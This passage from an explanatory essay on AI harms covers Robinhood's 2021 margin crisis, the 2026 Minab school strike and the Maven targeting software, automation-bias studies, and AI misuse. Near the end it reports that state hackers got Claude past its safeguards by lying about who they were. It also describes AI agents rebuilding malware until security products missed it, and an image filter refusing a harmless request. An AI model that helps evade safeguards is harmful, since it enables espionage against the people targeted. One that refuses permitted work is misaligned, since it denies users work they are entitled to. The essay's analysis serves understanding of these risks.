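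Adding *C* to the premium gives a total of *C*²/*K*, so a member that is already paying the premium owes four times as much if its main requirement doubles. With Robinhood's capital, the totals would be:

| Main requirement, *C* | Premium | Total |
|---|---|---|
| $0.4 billion | None | $0.4 billion |
| $0.7 billion | $0.3 billion | $1.0 billion |
| $1.0 billion | $1.1 billion | $2.1 billion |
| $1.3 billion | $2.2 billion | $3.5 billion |

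This is a fixed formula, with nothing learned from data. Robinhood's head of data science called the company's collateral charges a "black box" the day before the crisis, according to *Game Stopped* (2022), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Financial Services Committee. But the formula had been public for more than 14 years, so Robinhood could have read how the charges were calculated, unlike the Dutch parents, who could not find out why a model had picked them. Robinhood estimated its margin in Excel spreadsheets that left out the premium, and its operations staff first looked up the formula on the morning they received the bill.

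Robinhood's stress tests were also too mild. In mid-January, it ran one that doubled the NSCC's charge from the last day of 2020, giving about $146 million. Examiners from FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, had earlier suggested doubling the year's highest charge instead. That would have given about $600 million, still less than half of the value-at-risk charge alone. The NSCC had put Robinhood under "enhanced surveillance" in March 2020 without telling the company, but its monitoring did not reveal the hole in the spreadsheets.

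### The morning of 28 January

Robinhood had begun to tighten its limits before the margin call arrived. On 27 January, about 604,000 new customers downloaded its app, and the NSCC collected an extra $411 million from Robinhood during the day. That night, Robinhood capped each customer's holding in GameStop and five other stocks at $10,000.

At about 5:11 the next morning, Robinhood received an automated notice that it needed $3.7 billion on deposit. It had $696 million and had to find about $3 billion more by 10 a.m. Staff could not reach the NSCC at first. One of them asked a former head of the clearing business what would happen, "hypothetically", to a firm that could not pay, and he advised them to wake the senior leaders.

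Between 6:30 and 7:30 a.m., Robinhood began to block purchases of 13 volatile stocks, including GameStop. Fewer purchases would leave fewer unsettled trades, which would reduce the margin it owed on the following days. Meanwhile, its executives asked DTCC for relief. Shortly after 8:00, DTCC offered to cut the premium to less than $900 million, and at 9:11, 19 minutes before the market opened, it removed the premium. Robinhood now owed about $1.4 billion in total and paid the remaining $734 million on time.

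Robinhood blocked purchases because of a charge that it never had to pay, and kept the block in place for the rest of the day after the charge was waived. It still feared the next day's requirement, so it set out to raise money from investors. By 30 January its target had reached $3.5 billion. Robinhood estimated from its own modelling that it needed $2.5 billion more capital to return to normal trading. The formula determined the charge, but people at Robinhood decided how to respond to it, and people had earlier decided to run a fast-growing broker on so little capital.

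The margin call also does not explain every broker's restrictions. Interactive Brokers had excess capital of about $4.4 billion and a requirement of $1.3 billion, and it told the committee's staff that it had restricted trading to protect itself and its customers from wild price swings. E*TRADE stopped purchases of GameStop and the cinema chain AMC to reduce the number of orders, because its order system had run out of identification numbers the day before.

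Customers who already owned the shares had the clearest grievance, because the restrictions stopped many people from buying but left everyone free to sell. The value of GameStop shares held by Robinhood's customers fell from a peak of $2.6 billion before the block to $1.2 billion the next day. It is hard to say how much of that fall the block caused, because a price that had multiplied so quickly was likely to drop at some point. About three weeks later the shares were trading near $40, so the block also saved some would-be buyers from heavy losses.

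### The hedge fund theory

Within hours, politicians and customers accused Robinhood of protecting hedge funds, and the suspicion had some basis. Robinhood earned much of its revenue from "payment for order flow", fees that trading firms called market makers pay a broker for sending them its customers' orders. Citadel Securities was one of the largest of these firms, and a hedge fund under the same ownership had just invested in Melvin Capital, which was losing heavily on its bet against GameStop. Citadel Securities and Robinhood had also held a tense call the night before the block.

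The call between Robinhood and Citadel Securities was about fees. Robinhood based its fees on the gap between a share's buying and selling prices, which had become very wide for GameStop. The two companies settled on a cap of $0.003 per share. According to the House Financial Services Committee Republican staff's *The Chairwoman's Staff Report on the January 2021 Meme Stock Event* (2022), witnesses said nobody on the call had discussed restricting trades, and Citadel Securities learned of the restrictions from social media.

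That memo is openly partisan and meant to embarrass Democrats who had backed the theory. But the Democratic report also attributes the block to the margin call, and Robinhood's internal messages support both accounts. When an employee asked what had changed, the head of its clearing business replied, "we received a larger than expected call". In October 2021, the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, also attributed the restrictions to margin calls.

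Investors also sued, claiming that Robinhood and Citadel Securities had conspired, but a federal judge in Florida dismissed the claim, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2024. The courts decided only whether the complaint was strong enough to proceed and did not weigh evidence at a trial, so the messages that Congress obtained are better evidence against the theory than the rulings.

Robinhood denied the real reason for the trading halt, which made it easy for customers to suspect a worse one. On the evening of 28 January its chief executive, Vlad Tenev, said on television that there was no liquidity problem. The head of its clearing business had written "Huge liquidity issue" at 6:29 that morning, and Robinhood would have defaulted without the waiver.

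### The people who waived the charge

Robinhood was one of six firms that together owed $9.7 billion in premiums that morning, and DTCC waived the charge for all of them. Mid-level risk staff recommended the waiver. Timothy Cuddihy, who had the authority to decide, consulted senior colleagues because the sums were large. They feared that several brokers might default at once and that the NSCC would have to sell off their holdings in a turbulent market, possibly passing losses on to the remaining members. Cuddihy later said he had learned of Robinhood's trading block from Bloomberg.

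DTCC had waived premiums before, including one for Robinhood in March 2020. Between January 2019 and mid-February 2021, NSCC members incurred 307 premiums. The NSCC collected about 78% of them in full, reduced 10% and waived 12%. It was most likely to waive the largest premiums, so these percentages understate the share of the money it waived. Instinet, a broker for big institutions, incurred $67 billion in premiums over the period and paid about $17 billion. Robinhood paid less than 1% of the $2.5 billion calculated for it.

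The waivers made the premium a weaker deterrent. NSCC officials told the committee's staff that at least one member regularly risked the charge because it expected to be able to pay it or have it waived. On the morning of the crisis, a Robinhood executive assured colleagues that the company was too big for DTCC to shut down. He later said he had only wanted to calm them, but a firm that believed this would have less reason to avoid the charge.

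One broker, Man, had raised this problem in 2006, arguing that exceptions based on subjective judgement would undermine confidence in the margin process and that members should know the rules for granting them. The clearing houses replied that criteria fixed in advance would defeat the purpose of discretion. Both sides were partly right. The unwritten policy left brokers guessing, but on 28 January a rigid one would have pushed Robinhood, and perhaps others, into default.

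The NSCC first proposed a simpler charge that its staff could neither waive nor reduce, according to the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule Change* (2022). The version in the SEC's *Order Approving Proposed Rule Change* (2023) restored some discretion for extreme market conditions and specified who would have to approve a waiver. The new rule also caps the multiplier *C*/*K* at 2 and compares a broker's volatility charge with its full net capital, instead of only the part above the legal minimum. If the rule had applied from June 2020 to December 2021, it would have cut the number of premiums from 347 to 122 and their total from $51.3 billion to $17.4 billion.

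By Robinhood's figures, the cap alone would have reduced the premium to about $1.6 billion. The company still could not have paid that plus the ordinary margin. The broader measure of capital would have lowered the premium further, but staff would probably still have had to decide whether to enforce it.

The premium fits the pattern of integration harm better than that of a malfunction, because the formula worked as designed. It was meant to make risky trading expensive in advance, but its charges were largest when members were least able to pay. The case can show how a threshold turns a sudden change into a crisis, and how useful it is to have someone who can overrule a calculation before a deadline. It is not evidence that machine learning makes such crises more likely, since anyone with the inputs could have reproduced the result by hand.

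### When margin calls feed on themselves

Margin is procyclical, meaning it tends to amplify the market movements it responds to. For example, a fund might borrow to buy a $100 million portfolio, post the required 7% margin and hold another $3 million in cash. If volatility doubles and the margin rises to 14%, the fund's $10 million covers the margin on only about $71 million of assets, so it has to sell about $29 million. When many funds do this at once, prices fall faster, measured volatility rises and clearing houses ask for more margin.

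In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, clearing houses around the world raised their initial margin requirements by roughly $300 billion, according to a later review by the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision and two other international standard-setters. The increase was not entirely a spiral, since trading had also grown and the clearing houses needed more protection. The difficulty was that so many firms needed cash in the same few weeks.

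Energy companies had a similar problem in 2022, after Russia cut gas supplies to Europe. Power producers often sell electricity in advance at a fixed price. When market prices soared, producers had to post collateral against those contracts, even though they would earn the money back once they delivered the power. In September that year, Sweden and Finland offered their power companies tens of billions of dollars in credit and guarantees so that collateral demands would not bankrupt otherwise sound businesses.

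The NSCC's total requirement on 28 January 2021 was $33.5 billion, slightly above its peak in March 2020. According to Bodson, the 2020 increase had been spread fairly evenly, while the 2021 increase fell mostly on brokers that served individual investors. Unlike in the usual spiral, the margin call made Robinhood block purchases rather than sell its own assets, and the price fell because buyers had disappeared. The block relieved the pressure on Robinhood, which had a surplus of more than $1 billion at the NSCC the next day.

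Clearing houses can reduce the cycle by asking for more margin in quiet times, but then members pay for protection they seldom need. Faster settlement involves a smaller trade-off. DTCC estimated that settling trades after one day instead of two could reduce value-at-risk charges by about 40%, and the US market switched to one-day settlement in May 2024.

Changing the margin model also involves a compromise. *Clearing banks pick holes in VAR-based CCP margin models* (Clancy, June 2026) reported that newer value-at-risk models produce fewer sudden jumps in margin. But the banks that have to pay the margin complained that the models were harder to predict and sometimes set it too low.

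### Machine learning and herding

Clearing houses have been slower than most of the financial industry to adopt AI. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, 57% of financial market infrastructure firms, a group that includes clearing houses, said they used AI, the lowest share of any sector. Common uses across all the firms surveyed included cybersecurity, fraud detection and improving internal processes. Research is moving closer to the handling of money. Aldasoro and Desai (2026), in *AI agents for cash management in payment systems*, assessed how far generative AI could help manage cash during the day in the systems banks use for large payments. Those systems move money between banks and do not set margin.

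There are practical reasons to keep self-adjusting models out of margin calculations. Members need to predict their bills, and in the United States the SEC has to approve the method. The SEC took from May 2022 to February 2023 to approve the changes to the excess capital premium, a one-line formula. A model that retrained itself every week would be hard to fit into that process.

The greater concern is that many trading firms may sell at the same moment if they rely on similar models trained on similar data. Each sale moves the price that the other models use as input. Algorithmic monoculture is a related worry when employers share hiring software, but rejecting one applicant does not change the next applicant's score.

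A little similarity goes a long way. Suppose that *n* firms each make trading errors with a standard deviation of *s*, and that the correlation between any two firms' errors is *ρ*. The standard deviation of their combined error is

*s* × √(*n*[1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*])

If 100 firms each have a typical error of $10 million, their typical combined error is $100 million when the errors are independent and $1 billion when they are identical. At a correlation of 0.2, it is about $456 million. The errors can be correlated even if the firms don't communicate or share any intention.

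In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that wider use of AI in trading could lead firms to take similar positions and, in a crisis, to unintentionally act together in ways that make it worse. It also said that a trading model might learn that market stress is profitable and act to increase it. In November 2026 Cornelia Holthausen of the European Central Bank said that rapid advances in AI posed several risks to financial stability, according to Central Banking's *AI may be going too far, too fast* (2026).

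These are warnings about what could happen, and herding does not require AI. In October 1987 many American funds followed "portfolio insurance", a simple rule of selling as prices fell, and their selling contributed to a one-day drop of more than 22% in the Dow Jones index. Learning models might behave more alike than those funds did, or less alike because each firm trains its own.

No clearing house is publicly known to have lost money because of machine learning. That is only moderately reassuring, because the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, reported in October 2025 that most authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring how financial firms use AI. If similar models caused a wave of selling, clearing houses would first see a rise in volatility, and their ordinary formulas would produce larger margin calls.

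## The strike on a school in Minab and military targeting software

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, US forces struck a primary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. The US target database still listed the building as part of a naval base, although it had been a school for about ten years.

President Trump at first blamed Iran for the strike. Many critics blamed AI, because US forces were using an AI system called Maven to plan their strikes. The evidence points to an American missile and an outdated database entry, but how much the software contributed is still disputed.

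### What Maven does

US forces use the Maven Smart System, made by the American software company Palantir, to handle intelligence and plan strikes. The system grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 by using AI to pick out objects in drone footage. It combines satellite images, radar data, reports from human sources and other intelligence in one program. It can also suggest possible targets and help staff rank them and choose munitions (Albergotti, 2026, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*). Language models such as Anthropic's Claude scan and summarise documents for it. Planning that used to take hours or days now takes minutes, but people still approve the strikes.

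According to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), US and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war and 13,000 in the first month. A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds, but no one had to judge a target that quickly, because many people worked in parallel and had prepared some of the targets long before the war.

The Minab site was probably one of those. Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, believe it came from a list that US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, has compiled over decades. They said the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes a larger role for the software, reporting that Maven and Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Both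 accounts could be true if the system selected and ranked entries from the existing list, in which case the school's entry was wrong years before any software suggested it.

### How the school stayed on the list

The school building was once part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the strike, describes how the two sites were separated between 2013 and 2016, when a fence was built, the watchtowers were removed and three public entrances were opened. The new school had a sports field and blue and pink walls, and it had maintained an online presence for years. Its play area is visible on Google Earth as early as 2017, according to a Washington Post analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

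The Defense Intelligence Agency, which supplies the US military with data on foreign sites, continued to label the building as part of the base. The Decoder, summarising a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that an intelligence analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool. That tool had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected its entry.

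The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual input. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised long-standing deficiencies in 2020.

Before the strike, CENTCOM officers reportedly took the target's coordinates from the old entry without checking it against current images. The New York Times reported that their imagery was seven years old. The age of the imagery can't be the whole explanation, because a picture from 2019 should already have shown the playground.

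There were other chances to catch the mistake. Albergotti writes that reviewers normally look at each target again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and that if something looks odd they can ask for software to compare old and new satellite images pixel by pixel. But a reviewer with only outdated information has little reason to ask. US doctrine also includes an optional step, target vetting, to test the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. It is unclear whether CENTCOM carried it out.

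CNN reported in July that commanders had received warnings about old data. Two of its sources said senior commanders ignored the warnings out of "expediency", because they did not want to delay the target lists, according to Consortium News' *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre* (2026).

The military was also short of people who knew how to do this work. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism. By 2017 he could barely find people to fill the posts. He still thought a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

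### Many checks on one entry

Several layers of review protect much less when they all use the same information. Suppose three reviewers each catch 90% of wrong entries. If they work from independent evidence, one wrong entry in 1,000 gets past all three. If they all consult the same outdated record, the second and third reviewers miss whatever the first one missed, and one in ten gets through.

The expected number of mistaken strikes is *N* × *e* × *m*, where *N* is the number of targets, *e* is the share of entries that are wrong and *m* is the share of wrong entries that the checks miss. With 13,000 targets and an invented error rate of 1%, 130 entries would be wrong. Independent checks that together missed 0.1% of these would let through 0.13 on average, so probably none. Checks that all used the same record and missed 10% would let through 13. If reviewers missed half because they were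 rushed, 65 would get through.

Lawyers take part in the American targeting process, but Just Security notes that a legal review that relied on the agency's old label would not have exposed the error. Faster software raises *N*, and also raises *m* if the reviewers get no extra time or staff.

### Counting the dead

Estimates of the death toll range from 156 to 182. The lowest is the Minab prosecutor's final count, which Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) lists as 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child. Of the dead pupils, 73 were boys, although most reports describe a girls' school. Shalev's *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026) reports that UN investigators counted 157 dead, including 123 children.

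Earlier figures were higher. In March, UN human rights chief Volker Türk cited a reported 168 dead in OHCHR's *Statement by UN Human Rights Chief Volker Türk* (2026). The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) put the toll at 175 or more. Cohen's CNN article, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reported that Iranian state media gave a total of 182, made up of 168 children and 14 adults. The prosecutor's and investigators' counts are probably the most accurate because they are later and almost identical.

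Crust News reports that two missiles hit the school, while Just Security reports three. After the first explosion, the head teacher reportedly moved pupils into a prayer room and phoned parents to collect them. The next missile hit that room. If the military programmed all the missiles in advance, nobody may have looked at the results of the first before the others arrived.

### Iran, AI or human error

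On 7 March, Trump told reporters that the strike was "done by Iran" but offered no evidence, ProPublica reported. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, stood beside him and said only that the matter was under investigation. The next day, the research group Bellingcat authenticated a video of a Tomahawk missile striking beside the school. Only the United States is known to have fired Tomahawks in this war. By 9 March, according to The Daily Beast, Trump was saying "I just don't know enough about it" and that he would accept whatever the investigation found.

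This was the simplest kind of bad-actor account, and it lasted about two days. On 10 March Hegseth alleged that Iranian forces were using schools to launch attacks, but the known evidence suggests the Minab building was only a school. Crust News reports that Trump said in June, "Nobody did that on purpose."

Reports that US forces had used Claude in the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and a public quarrel between the Pentagon and Anthropic had already drawn attention to military AI. More than 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to Hegseth to ask how much the military had used AI in Iran. But officials familiar with the preliminary inquiry told The New York Times (2026) in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. A week later, Albergotti's sources blamed people, saying that analysts had overlooked small changes in satellite images and had either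 missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the database.

At least one analyst did see the change and recorded it in the 2019 note, but the information didn't reach the people who needed it because the military's databases weren't connected. This was still a human failure, but more by the officials who ran the databases that way for years than by an inattentive analyst.

In September 2026 Bloomberg reported on an unreleased Pentagon review that cited stale intelligence, staff cuts and overreliance on AI. According to Crust News, a small outlet hostile to the administration, Bloomberg reported on 15 October that the review had been nearly finished for months and that Hegseth's advisers wanted it withheld until after the midterm elections on 3 November. O'Connor wrote that the Pentagon had still not published its findings as of 26 November.

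"Humans, not AI" and "overreliance on AI" could both be true. People let the entry go out of date, and other people may then have trusted software that presented it as a current target. Just Security warns of this possibility, saying a system like Maven could lend an old mistake "a false aura of analytical confidence". Overreliance could also mean that commanders planned the war around the software's speed and left too little time for checking. A warning on old entries might help in the first case, but in the second, officers would have no time to act on it. Without the review, outsiders can't tell which of these happened, or whether both did.

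The staff cuts are better documented. The Intercept (2026) reported in July that the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence went from 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of that year. The Pentagon also scrapped a database of civilian harm and began to develop an AI assistant to speed up assessments. The cuts came before the strike and could have contributed to it, but nobody has shown that the staff who were cut would have examined the Minab entry.

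### A weapon meant to kill other people

"Non-malicious" is an awkward description of a missile strike, because a missile that destroys the building it was aimed at has worked, unlike a tax office that ruins a family. Those who planned the Minab strike wanted to destroy a military building and presumably accepted that they would kill anyone inside, but as far as anyone knows, they did not want to kill schoolchildren.

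Hoffmann's CSET study classes AI targeting systems as harm by design. That category fits an attack on the naval base next door, but the pupils' deaths fit better as a failure of human oversight, or possibly under none of her AI categories if Maven turns out to have played no real part. A database that gives each incident one label could record only the system's purpose or the mistake that killed the pupils. Labeling the strike "harm by design" would wrongly suggest that somebody wanted the children dead, while "accident" would leave out the warnings that commanders reportedly ignored.

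The laws of war cover duties as well as motives. Armed forces may attack only military objectives and must do everything feasible to verify that a target is one. If they are in doubt about a school, they must presume that it is civilian. Just Security finds it hard to reconcile that duty with the use of such old data for a fixed building that anyone could inspect on commercial satellite images. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) also concluded that the outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

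A breach of these duties is not automatically a war crime. Just Security argues that the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, requires intent and knowledge, and that an error from an outdated database is far from meeting that standard. The United States has also not joined the treaty. A more realistic charge would be dereliction of duty under American military law, which requires only negligence but would apply only to service members.

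On 17 September, the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, explains that the finding rests on a reckless failure to verify the target, though he thinks the mission could have made a more convincing case. According to Crust News, the mission judged the failure to keep the database current to be worse than negligence. The State Department rejected the report as lacking credibility.

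According to Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, the mission concluded that the US had intentionally targeted the school building and rejected the idea that a missile had missed the base. Aiming at the building does not mean that the attackers knew it was a school, and a reckless failure to verify the target would make little sense if they had known. The mission's standard of "reasonable grounds" is also lower than a criminal conviction requires.

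The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether recklessness is enough, and about what commanders knew. Just Security, working from the preliminary findings, argued that commanders were unlikely to be liable unless someone had specifically warned them of the misclassification. CNN's later report of ignored warnings weakens that defence but doesn't remove it, because a general warning that target data is old doesn't tell commanders that a particular building is a school. But an officer who knows the list contains old entries and uses it unchecked to save time is reckless in the ordinary sense, because they are knowingly risking other people's lives.

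### Lavender and the accepted error rate

Israel's reported use of an AI system in Gaza raises a harder question about intent, because the officers involved reportedly knew roughly how often it was wrong. Yuval Abraham described the system in *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and the Hebrew news site Local Call, based on interviews with six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers.

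They said that Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. At its peak it marked as many as 37,000 people, though the total depended on the threshold score, which changed during the war. Staff checked a sample of several hundred by hand and found that about 10% were wrong. The army then approved the list for wide use. One officer spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a strike, mostly to confirm that the target was a man.

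If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. That figure does not include relatives and neighbours. Two of the officers said that in the first weeks of the war the army allowed strikes that would kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant.

The Israeli military replied that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said its analysts had to examine each target independently and confirm that it was lawful under international law. The two sides agree that the database exists but disagree about whether officers treated its output as a list of people to kill. The matching accounts of six insiders are substantial evidence, but only the military's own records could show how much checking took place.

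Expecting to kill bystanders counts as oblique intent on the lawyers' scale, but the laws of war permit it if the civilian deaths are not excessive in relation to the military advantage. An army can cause civilian deaths knowingly, lawfully and without malice, so motive is an even poorer guide to harm in war than it was in the welfare cases. The Minab planners apparently expected no children in the building, so their failure was in verifying the target rather than in weighing civilian lives against military advantage.

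### How well people check a machine

Military officials often answer concerns about targeting software by saying that a person approves every strike. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tested how much protection this gives in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Volunteers saw a quick series of images, each marked as an enemy or a civilian. One image then reappeared without its mark, and the volunteer had to remember whether it was an enemy or a civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed, and the volunteer could change the answer before deciding whether to fire.

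The robot's opinions were random, yet volunteers reversed their answers in most of the cases where it disagreed, and their accuracy fell substantially. For example, if a reviewer is right 70% of the time alone, the machine disagrees at random in half of all cases, and the reviewer reverses their answer in 60% of those, the reviewer's accuracy falls to 58%.

The experiment is good evidence that people may defer to a machine even over a decision to kill, but the volunteers were not soldiers and the task was mostly a test of memory. The machine was also guessing, and no army would knowingly deploy a system that guesses. If the machine were right 90% of the time, the same volunteers would do better by deferring more often. People should defer only when the machine is right, but the experiment gave them no way to tell when it was.

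Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a person or an AI system. Those who knew least about AI tended to distrust it slightly. Automation bias was most apparent in people with a little knowledge, and it levelled off among the most experienced. These were members of the public too, but the result suggests that a short introduction to a system like Maven could make officers trust it more without making them better at spotting its errors.

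Military crews have acted on a computer's error, and have also made errors when the computer was correct. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile system in Kuwait misidentified a returning British Tornado jet as an incoming missile, and its crew fired, killing the two airmen. In 1988 the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The ship's combat system correctly recorded that the plane was climbing, but sailors reported that it was descending towards them.

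### Whether better software would save civilians

The Minab strike can also be used to argue for more AI. A program that compared current images with old ones, or searched the internet, might have found the school. Reuters found the school in a list of Iranian businesses. Albergotti argues on these grounds that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that automatic checks against services such as Google Maps could flag suspicious entries for a person to examine. Larry Lewis and Andrew Ilachinski had proposed similar uses in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022), including software that warns of civilians near a target or of changes since the last assessment.

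This is a strong argument for a particular tool, which need not be very advanced. A rule that blocked any strike on an entry more than a year old until someone had looked at a new image would have stopped the Minab strike too, provided that officers followed it. The argument is a weaker defence of the software US forces actually used, because Maven was in service that day and the school stayed on the list.

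The public evidence on Maven is mostly about its speed and how well it recognizes objects. A 2024 CSET study of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps found that about 20 people using Maven could match the output of a targeting cell that had needed about 2,000 people during the invasion of Iraq. Bloomberg reported the same year that the corps's soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. Image recognition has probably improved since then. Neither result measures civilian deaths, and a system that identifies every tank correctly can still have a school listed as a barracks in its database.

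More accurate strikes could still kill more civilians in total if armies attack more targets. If software halves the number of civilians killed per strike but armies use it to carry out three times as many strikes, total civilian deaths rise by 50%. Albergotti, who compares military AI to self-driving cars that crash less often than people do, concedes this point. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that armies mainly use these systems to generate as many valuable targets as possible, and that officers have very little time to review them.

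Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges. AI that copies existing military tasks can speed up that kind of error. Militaries rarely ask for features that protect civilians, he said, so suppliers don't build them. Lewis sees the greatest risk in militaries not checking the results afterwards, because without checks they can't know whether their tools are making things better or worse. Within a week of the Minab strike, the military had completed the first two stages of its standard damage assessment, which indicated that the US was responsible. In July, Cohen reported that military leaders had still not ordered the third stage, a review of the intelligence behind the strike.

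## Deliberate misuse of AI in cyberattacks, fraud and biology

Nobody is known to have wanted the harm in the welfare, hiring and targeting cases. The bad-actor account fits criminals and government hackers who use AI well, because they intend harm or at least want something they can get only by harming others. There is good evidence that they use AI, but it is harder to establish how much of the damage depended on it. It is also harder to judge how seriously to take the threat of an AI-assisted biological attack, which could be far worse than anything that has happened so far.

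### From a threat to a probability

A threat model is a description of how a specific actor could use a capability against a target to cause harm. "Terrorists might use a chatbot to make a virus" is too vague to count, because it leaves out who the terrorists are, what they can already do and whom they would attack. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, describe a similar sequence from actor to harm, which they call the "Misuse Chain". The actor needs an AI capability and usually other resources, such as laboratory equipment or convincing social media accounts. The misuse then has to reach its victims, and afterwards somebody may limit the damage or punish the culprit. Governments and companies can intervene at any of these points, several of which don't involve AI.

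Marginal uplift is how much more an attacker can do with AI than with the means already available. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) measures it against public tools such as a search engine. A chatbot that repeats a textbook page may give a dangerous answer, but it provides almost no uplift to someone who could have found the textbook in five minutes.

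Suppose a small group wants to carry out a biological attack. A chain of probabilities shows how uplift at one stage affects the group's overall chance of success. The figures here are invented, and each assumes that the group has completed the earlier stages.

| Stage | With the internet only | With AI as well |
|---|---|---|
| Work out a usable plan | 20% | 80% |
| Obtain the materials unnoticed | 10% | 10% |
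| Succeed in the laboratory | 5% | 7% |
| Cause the intended harm | 20% | 20% |
| All four stages | 0.02% | 0.11% |

The group's overall chance of success is the product of its chances at each of the four stages. AI raises it from 1 in 5,000 to about 1 in 890, a factor of 5.6, although the attack would still almost certainly fail. If suppliers checked their customers more carefully and halved the group's chance at the second stage, its overall chance would also halve, with or without AI.

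The expected extra harm from AI in a year is *N* × *H* × (*P*₁ − *P*₀), where *N* is the number of groups that try, *H* is the harm from one success, and *P*₁ and *P*₀ are the chances of success with and without AI. If ten such groups tried each year and a success killed 100,000 people, AI would add about 920 expected deaths a year, though in most years nobody would die. The formula leaves out any increase in the number of groups that try, which AI might cause if it made the task look feasible.

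### The case for putting misuse first

Misuse accounts for a minority of the incidents in Hoffmann's sample, but its worst outcomes are very large, and a simple count gives a voice-cloning fraud the same weight as an epidemic. The Dutch tax authority ruined families one at a time, over years in which somebody could have stopped it, whereas a contagious virus would keep spreading whatever its makers did next. This argument depends on the estimated probabilities. If the true chance of success in the laboratory were a hundredth of the figure in the table, expected deaths would also be a hundredth as high, so researchers have good reason to measure the probability of each stage instead of guessing.

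Attackers also adapt to defences, which the faulty Arkansas home-care formula could not do. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an espionage group, probably Russian, whose AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malicious software and rebuilt the software until it went undetected. Institutions can resist correction too, as the Dutch parents discovered, but officials who ignore a warning are seldom looking for a new way to cause the same harm. A defence's success against attackers last year is therefore weak evidence that it will work next year.

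Finally, a handful of companies make the most capable AI models and can restrict everyone's access by filtering requests or banning users, whereas thousands of employers and welfare offices would each have to fix their own scoring systems. Anderljung and Hazell think such restrictions are justified when the potential harm is high, other measures are insufficient and there is a targeted way to intervene. They warn of a "misuse-use tradeoff", because a crude restriction can prevent more good uses than bad ones. For example, in 2023 the filter on OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 blocked a request for a picture of Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat.

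Filters have improved since then, but the trade-off remains. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that the company's new model, Beam, refused or deflected 88.9% of harmful requests in its tests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones. Beam is also an open-weight model, so anyone can download it and run it without the company's supervision. Users with full access to a model can often remove its safeguards. In early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, they only had to delete a few lines of code. Control over access is a strong reason to focus on misuse while only a few companies have a dangerous capability, but a much weaker one after somebody has released a comparable open model.

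### Cyberattacks carried out largely by AI

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group of hackers using its Claude models for espionage and attributed the campaign to the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published that November, says the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. The hackers got past Claude's safeguards by lying about who they were. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps. At one stage the AI worked for one to four hours, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results.

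These figures measure labour rather than harm. A state hacking service could presumably have attacked the same 30 organisations with more staff, so the AI mostly added speed and scale. The AI also produced false findings, such as passwords that did not work, so the hackers had to check everything it reported. But they relied mainly on freely available tools, which makes it easier for less capable groups to copy the approach.

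Anthropic's September 2026 report covers misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. One group, which had self-repairing software, attacked more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone parts and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government body in North Africa.

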